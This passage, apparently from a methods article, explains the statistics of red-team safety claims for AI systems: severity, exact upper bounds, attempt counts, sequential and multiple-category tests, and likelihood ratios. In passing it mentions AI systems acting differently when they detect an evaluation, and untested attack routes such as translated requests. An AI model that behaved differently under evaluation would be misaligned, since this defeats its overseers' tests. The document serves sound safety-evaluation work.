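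A control can only include weaknesses that its builders know about. Kaur warns that it may also overstate the red team's ability if the system under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies the remaining risk as an unknown attack method that would have exposed a failure if the testers had used it. The paper suggests giving red teams unrealistic advantages to make tests more conservative, but still considers such tests better at showing that vulnerabilities exist than at guaranteeing that none do. Navaie wants several teams to test each safety claim and others to try to break published results. This would help in the translation example only if at least one team thought to translate its requests.

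### Severity and the p-value

Severity here is one minus the p-value under the unsafe null, so a sceptical statistician could object that it is only a p-value with a new name. The threshold at which severity reaches 0.95 is the upper bound of a 95% confidence interval, and a graph of p-values for every possible threshold would contain the same information as a graph of severities.

Mayo and Spanos reply that relying on a single p-value or interval encourages mistakes that severity avoids. In their example, a sample mean of 12.4 gives a one-sided interval of "above 12". This interval includes 12.5, but the claim that the true mean is above 12.5 has a severity of only 0.309. The interval treats all the values inside it alike, so it does not show how poor the evidence for that claim is.

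Severity also determines which p-value is relevant. The p-value from a test of the safe null does not measure how well a report supports "below 1%", so a developer who started from that null would need a separate calculation.

The more important difference is that a severe test must have been able to find the fault. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Mayo's 2018 book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, severe testers consider good long-run performance insufficient and want to know how well a test probed the particular claim. In the translation example, a p-value of 0.049 would be correct for the binomial model, but the claim about real attackers would not have passed a severe test. If a developer tests the unsafe null and fully describes the red team's methods, though, the word "severity" adds little to what a careful reader could work out from the p-value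 and the description.

### Base rates

Severity describes the test, so it doesn't give the probability that the claim is true. The philosopher Colin Howson argued that this makes Mayo's account unsound. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, explains the objection with a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is wrong 5% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the probability of disease is only about 1.9%, because false positives from the many healthy people far outnumber true positives. Yet a healthy person would test negative 95% of the time, so the claim "this person has the disease" seems to have passed a severe test.

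The same can happen with red-team results. Suppose that 90% of the systems tested have an attack success rate of exactly 1%, and the other 10% have a rate of 0.1%. A test with 300 attempts will show no successes for 4.9% of the first group and 74% of the second. 37% of the systems with no successes will therefore have the 1% rate, although the claim "below 1%" has a severity of 0.95 for each of them.

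Mayo replies to Howson that hypothesis tests are for cases where no such frequency is available. A tester who knows how common the disease is and has chosen the person at random should use that information to calculate the probability directly. Dethier agrees, and finds that the founders of classical statistics and modern textbooks make the same distinction. Howson's example therefore does not show that severe testing is unsound.

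The objection from another critic, Peter Achinstein, is more modest and harder to dismiss. He argues that people want good reasons to believe a hypothesis, and that passing a severe test may not provide them. Dethier replies that critics have not shown that the probability of a hypothesis is what matters, but also doubts that Mayo's arguments would persuade anyone who did not already favour classical statistics. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) takes a position closer to the critics', in which accepting a hypothesis is justified only if the test is strong enough relative to the hypothesis's prior probability (its probability before the test).

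Achinstein has a point when the decision is whether to release an AI system, because the expected harm depends on how likely the system is to be unsafe, and severity doesn't measure that. But a credible base rate is hard to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes the record of successful attacks on leading systems. That record is a reason to doubt a claim of "below 1%" before any test, but it does not establish what share of systems meet that standard.

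### Stopping rules

Severity also depends on when the tester planned to stop. Report A's severity of 0.74 assumes the red team planned to make 500 attempts. Suppose it had instead planned to stop at the third success, which came on attempt 500. A less favourable result would then be a third success on an earlier attempt, and a system at exactly 1% would give such a result 88% of the time. The severity would therefore be 0.88, although the numbers of attempts and successes were the same.

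Many Bayesian statisticians consider this a defect, because the tester's plan does not affect the system. They accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in the observed data depends only on how probable each competing hypothesis makes those data. For any two values of p, the ratio of these probabilities is the same under both plans. Bayes factors are a measure of evidence based on such ratios. Mayo's 2025 article responds to van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend Bayes factors and accept that the stopping rule does not change them.

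Mayo argues that a measure that ignores the stopping rule can't detect a tester who keeps going until the result looks good. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) makes the same argument about searching through data for a favourable result, which also leaves the ratio unchanged. For example, a developer might claim an attack success rate below 1% if the first 300 attempts all fail. Otherwise, the developer continues to 500 attempts and makes the claim if only one succeeds. Each rule on its own would falsely certify a system with a true rate of exactly 1% less than 5% of the time, but the combined procedure does so 6.9% of the time. If the developer reports one success in 500 without mentioning the earlier check, the severity appears to be 0.96 but is actually 0.93.

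Mayo has the stronger case where developers test their own systems, because they decide when to stop testing and benefit from a good result. But under her approach, outside reviewers cannot calculate the severity of a published result unless the developer discloses the stopping rule.

### Errors in the model

Errors in the assumptions also make the severity figures wrong. If the judge misses half of all successful attacks, a system with a true rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 0.5%, and report C's severity for "below 1%" would fall from 0.95 to 0.78. Dependence between attempts can lower severity even more. If the 300 attempts were ten versions each of 30 templates, and all versions of a template succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 30 independent attempts and its severity would be 0.26.

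These mistakes would distort a p-value or a Bayes factor just as much, so they give no reason to prefer either to severity. Mayo acknowledges that error probabilities are calculated within a statistical model and that researchers must check the model separately. Mayo and Spanos describe a further test for doing this, whose null hypothesis is that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Rejecting it shows that something is wrong with the model, but does not identify the fault. If the assumptions pass a demanding check, researchers can use the model to test the original claim.

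Report A's red team could check whether its three successes came from the same template, although the check would be weak with so few successes. The red teams in Reports B and C cannot do this, because a list of only failures looks the same whether or not the attempts were independent. To find out whether their attempts tend to succeed together, those teams would have to run the attempts against a system weak enough for some to work.

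## Upper bounds and the number of attempts they need

A test at the 1% threshold shows only whether the data support the claim that the attack success rate is below 1%. Report A's three successes in 500 attempts do not support that claim, but they may support a weaker one. A tester can check by repeating the test of the unsafe null at higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Report A's p-value | Does report A support "below the threshold"? |
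|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.758 | No |
| 1% | 0.264 | No |
| 1.5% | 0.058 | No |
| 1.6% | 0.041 | Yes |
| 2% | 0.010 | Yes |

Report A's 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 1.54% and contains every threshold at which the test fails to reject the unsafe null. The test rejects it at any higher threshold. A developer who knows the upper bound therefore doesn't need a separate test for each threshold, because the data support a claim such as "below 1%" whenever the bound is lower than 1%.

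### The exact bound and the rule of three

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method for calculating such a bound in 1934. For k successes in n attempts, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound U is the rate that solves

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k) = 0.05

where the binomial formula gives each term at p = U. The left side is the p-value under the unsafe null, which falls steadily as the assumed rate rises, so there is only one solution. (If every attempt succeeds, the bound is 100%.) *From Deferral to Learning* (2025), a paper on systems in which weaker language models pass some questions to stronger ones, proves that the solution is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Most spreadsheets can calculate this. For report A, the formula is BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 497).

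With no successes, only the first term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05. Its solution is

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) derives this bound from the test of the unsafe null, whose p-value after n failed attacks is (1 − p₀)ⁿ.

There is also a version simple enough for mental arithmetic. Taking logarithms of (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n · ln(1 − U) = −2.996. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 article titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

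| Result | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| Report B (0 in 100) | 2.95% | 3% |
| Report C (0 in 300) | 0.994% | 1% |
| Report A (3 in 500) | 1.54% | Does not apply |

The rule slightly overstates the bound. This affects the verdict for report C, because the exact bound is below 1% and the rule gives 1%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for losing its simplicity as soon as an event occurs. The same shortcut still works after a success, but with numerators that are harder to remember: 4.74 for one success, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. Report A's three successes in 500 attempts therefore give an approximate bound of 7.75/500, or 1.55%.

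A small test can show that an error rate is below a threshold if the threshold is high enough. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports that an evaluator produced no false positives across 20 components. The upper bound on its false-positive rate is 13.9%, which is below the 20% threshold the protocol had set in advance, so the evaluator passed. The paper adds that this does not mean the evaluator never produces false positives.

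Readers need both k and n to calculate a bound, but developers often leave them out. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits developers' published results and points out that a reported 0%, without a denominator or a rounding convention, does not establish that the count was zero. Two successes in 500 attempts also round to 0%. The upper bound would be 1.25% with two successes and 0.60% with none, so only the result with no successes would support "below 1%". In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate.

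### Wilson and normal-approximation bounds

Two other methods are common, and both can give different answers when successes are few. The normal approximation takes the observed share and adds a multiple of its estimated standard error:

U = k/n + 1.645 × √[(k/n)(1 − k/n)/n]

With no successes, k/n is zero, so the term under the square root is also zero. The interval therefore has zero width, and the upper bound is 0% whether the red team made ten attempts or 10,000. This happens because the formula estimates variation only from the observed results, which don't vary when every attempt fails.

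The Wilson method avoids the collapse. For each possible rate, it calculates how much results would vary if that were the true rate, and it keeps the rates that are close enough to the observed share given that variation. With zero successes in n attempts, its upper bound is 2.71/(n + 2.71), where 2.71 is the square of 1.645.

| Result | Exact | Wilson | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report B (0 in 100) | 2.95% | 2.63% | 0% |
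| Report C (0 in 300) | 0.994% | 0.894% | 0% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.95% | 0.89% | 0.53% |
| Report A (3 in 500) | 1.54% | 1.49% | 1.17% |

The normal approximation is unreliable when there are few successes. If a system's true attack success rate is 1%, a test of 100 attempts will have no successes 36.6% of the time, and the approximation then gives an upper bound of zero. Its nominal 95% bound is therefore at or above the true rate only 63.4% of the time.

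Wilson's method comes much closer, but it doesn't guarantee the 5% limit on false certification. It allows a claim of "below 1%" after 268 attempts without a success, and a system with an attack success rate of exactly 1% produces that result 6.8% of the time. The exact method requires 299 attempts. If a safety case states a 5% limit, it should use the exact bound, which is no harder to compute with modern software.

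A published bound can also be hard to interpret because "95%" may refer to a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests AI agents that manage computer networks against instructions hidden in the material they read. With a policy gate in place, the agents took no unsafe action in 240 attack scenarios, and the benchmark gives an upper Wilson bound of 1.58%, which is the top of a two-sided interval. The one-sided exact bound would be 1.24%. Neither bound supports a claim that the rate is below 1%, but the one-sided bound would support a claim that it is below 1.5%.

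### What 95% means

The 95% means that if testers use the exact method repeatedly, at least 95% of their bounds will be at or above the true rate of the system they tested, provided the binomial model holds. If 1,000 red teams each made 300 attempts against a system with a true rate of exactly 1%, on average about 49 would have no successes and report a bound of 0.994%, which is too low. The rest would report bounds above 1%, which are correct. A reader who saw only one of the 49 reports could not tell that its bound was wrong.

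The method therefore does not establish a 95% probability that p is below 0.994% in report C. That probability also depends on how common safe systems were before the test. The 95% does not cover attacks unlike those the red team tried.

The words "at least" matter because successes come in whole numbers, which makes the exact method what statisticians call conservative. With 100 attempts, its lowest possible bound is 2.95%, so it can never give too low a bound for a system whose true rate is 1%.

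Upper bounds are conservative, which can mislead people who use them as estimates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this caution can harm later predictions and decisions, and argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative". For example, an older system with 5 successes in 1,000 attempts has an upper bound of 1.05%, and a new one with report B's result has a bound of 2.95%. A buyer who chose the system with the lower bound would take the older one, even though no attack on the new system succeeded and its bound is higher only because it was tested with fewer attempts. Upper bounds work well for checking a claim against a threshold, but they are a poor way to rank systems tested with different numbers of attempts.

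### Lower bounds

A lower bound is the lowest rate consistent with the data. It comes from testing the safe null at every threshold, and the data show a breach when the lower bound is above the threshold. Report A's one-sided lower bound is 0.16%, so its three successes show that p is above 0.16%, but not that it is above 1%. Reports B and C have lower bounds of zero.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, use both kinds of bound to measure how often language models give catastrophic answers in multi-turn conversations. For each of 68 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, they start from a harmful target request and have other models generate related but less harmful questions. They link questions that are similar but not nearly identical in meaning, then draw sequences of questions by stated rules. One rule follows the links towards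 the target request, another adapts to the model's refusals, and a third picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak prompt. For each combination of scenario and rule, they sample 50 sequences, have GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculate a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

DeepSeek-R1 had the worst result, with a median interval of 72.1% to 93.5% in the cybercrime scenarios with random questions and jailbreaks. Amazon's Nova Premier had a median interval of 0 to 7.1% under the same conditions. Zero catastrophic answers in 50 sequences would give that same interval.

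The lower bound for DeepSeek-R1 is strong evidence that it is dangerous, but the upper bound for Nova Premier is weak evidence that it is safe. Even with no catastrophic answers in 50 sequences, the one-sided upper bound is 5.8%, so a test of this size can't show that the rate is below 1%. Three catastrophic answers would be enough to show that it is above 1%.

Wang and colleagues bound the average success rate over a stated distribution of conversations. The lower bound also holds for a real attacker who can choose the best conversation from that distribution, because that attacker will do at least as well as the average. The upper bound does not, because the best conversation may succeed far more often than the average one.

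When harmful answers are very rare, random sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports that random sampling produced no harmful answers to one prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0 (a higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random). The paper's alternative is to search for harmful answers, using patterns in the model's internal activity to steer the search, and then add up the model's probabilities of producing the answers found. This method requires access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word or word fragment.

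If the search finds two different harmful answers with probabilities of 0.002% and 0.003%, the total probability of harm for that prompt is at least 0.005%. This bound holds regardless of sampling luck, provided the judge classified both answers correctly. A search that finds nothing gives a lower bound of zero and no upper bound.

### How many attempts a claim needs

The exact test also determines how many attempts a red team needs. To support the claim that the success rate is below 1%, it needs 299 attempts if none succeeds, 473 if one does and 628 if two do. With three successes, as in report A, it needs 773. The red team has to choose the number of attempts in advance.

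All of these tests keep false certification at or below 5%, but they differ in how often they pass a system that really is below 1%. The binomial formula gives these pass rates:

| Attempts | Most successes that pass | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.2% | True rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 93% | 46% |
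| 1,941 | 12 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 82% |

A system with a true rate of 0.5% is well below the threshold, yet it fails the 299-attempt test 78% of the time. The test has 80% power only if the true rate is about 0.075% or lower, which is less than a tenth of the threshold. This test needs the fewest attempts, but it suits only a developer who expects almost every attack to fail.

To have at least 80% power at a true rate of 0.5%, a tester needs 1,941 attempts and can allow up to 12 successes. Twelve successes would be an observed share of 0.62%, slightly higher than report A's 0.6%. That share supports the claim in the larger test because chance affects the observed share less when there are more attempts. The number of attempts needed rises steeply as the true rate approaches the threshold. At a true rate of 0.9%, a tester would need about 59,000 attempts for the same power, by the usual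 normal approximation.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves for the equivalent problem of showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They note that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produces rigorous evidence that it can't do it at rates relevant to policy. The underpowered evaluations they identify had too little chance of showing that a capability was absent, even if it was. Report B is the extreme case because it had no power to show a rate "below 1%".

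### Saving attempts with a sequential test

A test with a fixed number of attempts wastes some of them when the result becomes clear early. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore also propose a sequential probability ratio test, a method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Their abstract reports that for models that lack the capability, this test uses up to 40% fewer attempts on average without weakening the guarantees.

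The tester keeps a running score that compares how well two possible attack success rates fit the results so far. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, each failed attack adds ln(0.995/0.99), or about 0.005, to the score. Each successful attack adds ln(0.005/0.01), or about −0.693, which cancels the gain from roughly 138 failures. The tester declares the rate below 1% if the score reaches an upper limit, and stops without declaring this if the score falls to a lower limit.

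If the tester wants a false certification rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the upper limit is ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77. A system that no attack can break would reach it after 551 attempts. For a system with a true rate of 0.5%, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 1,230 attempts, 37% fewer than the 1,941 of the fixed test. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% would need about 700 attempts on average and would usually fail. An unlucky run can take longer than the fixed test.

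The saving also depends on the alternative hypothesis. A developer who is confident that the true rate is near zero would do better with the fixed test of 299 attempts, because this sequential test can't certify any system before attempt 551.

*agent-risk* (2026), on assessing changes to AI agents, includes a sequential test for certifying that an agent's rate of harm is below a limit. Its protection against false certification holds even when episodes are dependent, as long as an unsafe agent's chance of causing harm in each episode, given what happened in the earlier ones, is at or above the limit. Its guarantee of power requires independent episodes, so dependence could make a safe agent harder to certify.

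### Claims about rarer harms

The rule of three also gives the number of attempts needed to support a claim that the rate is below p₀, which is about 3/p₀ if none succeeds. Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten requires ten times as many attempts.

Kaur calculates how often existing prompt sets would elicit no harmful responses from a system whose true rate of harmful responses is 0.1%. The probability is 73.1% for StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59.4% for AdvBench, which has 520. Kaur calls these false-certification probabilities. They apply to a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, because certifying the same system as below 1% would be correct.

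| Threshold | Attempts needed with no success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, too few to support a claim of "below 0.1%". For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 attempts, even a test of 100,000 prompts would produce no harmful responses 36.8% of the time. Kaur recommends that developers at least publish the upper bound. If 520 prompts produce no harmful responses, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is useful even when it is far from the threshold that matters.

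### Ten kinds of harm

Developers usually test several kinds of harm together. Suppose a red team makes 299 attempts in each of ten categories, such as fraud, malware and weapons, and passes a category if no attempt succeeds. How well this works depends on what the developer wants to claim.

A claim that all ten rates are below 1% needs no correction for multiple comparisons if every category has to pass, but a safe system can often fail the test. If the true rate is 0.1% in every category, each one passes 74% of the time, and all ten pass only 5% of the time. With 773 attempts per category and up to three successes allowed in each, the chance that all ten pass rises to 92%. This takes 7,730 attempts in total, whereas a system with this rate needs only 473 for a 92% chance of passing in a single category.

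A developer who instead lists whichever categories passed needs the Bonferroni correction. Without it, there is a 40% chance that at least one category passes when all ten true rates are exactly 1%. The correction lowers the significance level for each test to 0.5%, which raises the requirement to 528 attempts per category, all unsuccessful, or 5,280 in total. The chance of any false certification then falls to about 4.8%. With only 300 attempts per category and no successes, the corrected upper bound for each category would be 1.75%.

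Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide a correction based on the Simes test, which is less strict when many of the p-values are low. The Simes test compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on, up to 5% for the largest. Ten results like report C's, each with a p-value of 0.049, would pass because the largest is below 5%, although none would pass the Bonferroni correction. However, the basic Simes test can only reject the hypothesis that all ten rates are at or above 1%. A developer who wants to name the safe categories needs an extended version, and the usual versions rely on assumptions about how the results are related.

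*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses the Bonferroni method to certify rules for when a language model should decline to answer. It limits two error rates, the first to 15% and the second to 50%, and splits a total error level of 10% equally between them. For the second error rate, one rule made 8 errors in 22 cases, or 36%, but failed because the upper bound was 56%, above the 50% limit. Another rule made 6 errors in 22 cases and passed, with an upper bound of 47%.

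The same correction protects a developer who tests several versions of a safeguard and keeps the best. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies it to the instructions for a language model that screens incoming requests. For each candidate set of instructions, the paper uses data separate from the training data to bound the share of malicious requests that the screening model lets through.

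A third possible claim is about the average rate over the ten categories. Averaging ten separate upper bounds of about 1% gives about 1% again, which is far too cautious because it assumes bad luck in every category at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar objection to combining rule-of-three estimates. Pooling the data gives zero successes in 2,990 attempts and an upper bound of 0.10% for an average that weights the categories equally. But a system with a rate of 1% for malware and zero for everything else also has an average of 0.10%, so the pooled bound can't support a claim about malware alone.

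## Likelihood ratios and prior probabilities

Report C rejects the unsafe null because a system with an attack success rate of 1% would withstand 300 attempts only 4.9% of the time. But a system with a rate of 0.5%, which satisfies the developer's claim, would withstand them only 22.2% of the time. The result is unusual for either system, but the p-value is calculated from only the 1% rate. A tester who wants to know how strongly the result favours one rate over the other has to compare the two probabilities.

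### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. For k successes in n attempts, the ratio for an unsafe rate pᵤ against a safer rate pₛ is

(pᵤ/pₛ)ᵏ × [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For report C, the likelihood ratio of a 1% success rate to a 0.5% rate is (0.99/0.995)³⁰⁰, or about 0.22. The report's result is therefore about 4.5 times as probable at 0.5% as at 1%. Neither rate is the starting assumption, so swapping them only inverts the ratio, from 0.22 to 4.5.

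By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a reader who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing report C, the odds afterwards are 4.5 to 1 in favour of 0.5%, a probability of 82%. The result therefore gives only modest support for 0.5%, even though it rejects the unsafe null at the 5% level.

How strongly a report supports a safer rate over 1% depends on which safer rate the tester chooses. The table gives each report's likelihood ratio for the safer rate against 1%. A ratio below 1 means the report is evidence for 1%.

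| Safer rate | Report A (3 in 500) | Report B (0 in 100) | Report C (0 in 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 0% | 0 | 2.7 | 20 |

Report C's p-value of 0.049 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1 only if the alternative hypothesis is a system that no attack can break. If the alternative is an attack success rate of 0.9%, which also satisfies the claim, the result provides almost no evidence for it over the null hypothesis.

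Report A slightly favours 0.5% over 1%, but it favours 1% over 0.1% by a factor of 11, because a system at 0.1% would rarely give three successes in 500 attempts. Report A tests "below 1%" more severely than report B, but report B favours 0.5% over 1% by a larger factor. The rankings differ because severity depends only on how the test behaves at the threshold, while the likelihood ratio also depends on the alternative.

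The likelihood ratio changes less abruptly than the result of a test. A single success among report C's 300 attempts would have prevented the developer from making the claim, but it would only have lowered the factor in favour of 0.5% from 4.5 to 2.3.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur uses likelihood ratios to calculate in advance how much evidence a red-team evaluation could provide. An evaluation's evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. Evidence for safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings. The most reassuring result is always zero successes, so for a test of report C's size, comparing attack success rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ceiling for safety is 4.5. Rescoring or aggregating the raw results later cannot raise this ceiling, because processing data does not add information.

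Kaur sets the acceptable rate at a fraction r of the elevated rate, usually half. With pₛ = r·pᵤ, the likelihood ratio for zero successes is

Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − r·pᵤ)]ⁿ

As the harm becomes rarer, Λ₀ approaches 1, the value at which the result favours neither rate. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77. A reader who began with even odds on the two rates would then give the lower one a probability of only about 56%.

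To make the result informative, the tester has to specify how far it must move the odds. Kaur calls this requirement τ. If τ is 0.5, zero successes must at least halve the odds of elevated risk, and if τ is 0.1 they must cut them to a tenth. The number of attempts needed is approximately

n ≈ −ln τ / [pᵤ(1 − r)]

Kaur's exact figures for r = 0.5 are:

| Elevated rate | Odds move by 2 | Odds move by 10 | Odds move by 100 |
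|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Report B's 100 attempts are too few to change the odds by even a factor of two. Report C has enough attempts to reject the unsafe null, which takes 299, but too few to change the odds by a factor of ten.

Kaur's two theorems apply the same formula to a tester who can afford at most N attempts. They give a boundary rate of about

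p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

If the elevated rate is above this boundary, zero successes in some feasible number of attempts will move the odds by the required factor (first theorem). If the rate is below it, no feasible test can do so, however varied its prompts (second theorem). With 100,000 attempts, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000.

Both theorems assume that attempts are approximately independent and that the scoring rule stays fixed. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers would raise the measured rate and could move a kind of harm above the boundary, but the claim would then cover borderline answers too. Kaur does not assert that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has measured the rates well enough. For harms below the boundary, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their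 benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The boundary depends on the tester's choices, so it is less definite than the word "theorem" may suggest. If the tester wants the odds to change by a factor of ten instead of two, the boundary rises to 4.6 in 100,000. If the tester compares the elevated rate with zero instead of with half that rate, it falls to 0.7 in 100,000. Once these choices are fixed, the number of attempts needed grows as the rate falls, as it does under the rule of three.

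### One success compared with none

Kaur also calculates when zero successes tell a tester more than one success would. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one success favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, while zero successes favour the lower rate by a factor of 1.30. The single success is the stronger evidence. The two are equally strong when the elevated rate is

p× ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

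For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this crossing rate is 0.133%. Above it, zero successes are the stronger evidence.

In the abstract, Kaur describes this as a clean result "outweighing a single reproduced failure", which is easy to misread. A clean result outweighs opposing evidence from one successful attack only when the higher rate being tested is between 0.133%, the crossing rate, and 0.267%. At 0.267%, one successful attack is no evidence either way, and above that it favours the lower rate. A system with a 1% rate, for example, would average 5.2 successful attacks in 520 attempts, so one is fewer than expected. Kaur calculates that at 1% a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one successful attack, on a logarithmic scale, but both results favour the lower rate. Kaur acknowledges in the body of the paper that the evidence from one successful attack changes direction.

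A single success can be much stronger evidence about whether the system can produce the forbidden behaviour at all. If the procedure reports a false success only 1% of the time, a reproduced success favours "capable" over "incapable" by a factor of about 100. If the behaviour is rare, seeing no successes barely changes those odds. Kaur warns against comparing this factor with the 0.77 for a clean benchmark, because the two ratios concern different pairs of hypotheses.

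### Discrimination and positive controls

The formula for zero successes also applies to red teams that devise their own attacks. Kaur replaces the two rates with q₁, the probability that the red team's procedure succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀, the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. If the procedure fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). The difference between these two failure probabilities determines the procedure's discrimination, or how well its failures separate unsafe systems from safe ones.

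Kaur illustrates this with invented figures, treating a whole red-team campaign as one trial. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which favours safety by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark comparing attack success rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a success to reach the same factor. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, a failure favours safety by a factor of only 1.5, and even five failed campaigns together give a factor of only 7.6.

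Both campaigns have the same 90% success rate against unsafe systems, but that rate alone does not determine how strong the evidence from a failed campaign would be. The red team that never thought to translate its requests would fail whether or not the system had the translation flaw, so the likelihood ratio is 1 after any number of attempts.

To estimate q₁, evaluators have to run the procedure against a positive control. Kaur argues that without the result, nobody can tell how much evidence a failure against the real target provides. Evaluators also need enough control runs. Suppose a team runs ten campaigns against the control and nine succeed. The 95% lower bound on q₁ is 61%. If q₀ is 10%, the team can then be confident at that level only that a failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of at least about 2.3, rather than the factor of nine implied by the observed 90% success rate.

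Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that evaluators already know to be acceptable. Where no estimate exists, Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀, which is cautious because it may understate the discrimination.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, but its main formulas are easy to check by hand, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and dates back to 1983. Kaur makes one mistake, writing in a caption that the evidence from two of the campaigns in a table differs by two orders of magnitude, when the figures given are 3.17 and 2.92 bits. The larger weakness is that Kaur assumes the harm rates, because published estimates are sparse, and has no developer's data for q₁ and q₀. The method also compares two exact rates, whereas a developer's claim of "below 1%" covers every rate from zero up to 1%.

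### Prior and posterior probabilities

Bayesian statistics can cover the whole range of possible attack success rates, p. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. The posterior gives the probability that p is below 1%, which neither a p-value nor a confidence bound can provide.

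The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After n attempts without a success, the posterior probability that p is below p₀ is

1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

This gives 73.8% for report A, 63.8% for report B and 95.1% for report C. These are very close to the severities of 0.736, 0.634 and 0.951, because with a uniform prior the posterior probability is the same as the severity of a test with one extra attempt. Posterior probability and severity still mean different things, and they don't agree under other priors.

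A uniform prior gives the claim "below 1%" a probability of only 1% before the test and puts half of the total on rates above 50%, so it is not neutral. The 300 failed attempts in Report C outweigh this because they practically rule out high rates. The prior has little effect on rates close to the threshold, since it gives the range from 0 to 1% the same probability as the range from 1% to 2%.

A reader with more definite expectations would choose a different prior. Suppose that the reader is sure the rate is below 2%, gives some probability to the range below 1%, and spreads the probability evenly within each range. The posterior probabilities of "below 1%" are then:

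| Prior probability of "below 1%" | After report A | After report B | After report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (sceptical) | 25% | 23% | 70% |
| 50% (even) | 74% | 73% | 95% |
| 90% (optimistic) | 96% | 96% | 99% |

If a safety case requires a probability of 95%, all three reports meet the requirement for the optimist and none does for the sceptic. Report B passes with the optimistic prior even though its 100 attempts could never reject the unsafe null. The optimist was already 90% sure before the test, which added only six percentage points.

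A developer might try to justify an optimistic prior by citing its record with earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give a formula for how much confidence such a record supports. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give 90%. But the developer would have to know that all eight earlier systems had true attack success rates below 1%, and the new system would have to resemble them. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

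### Failure rates too low to test

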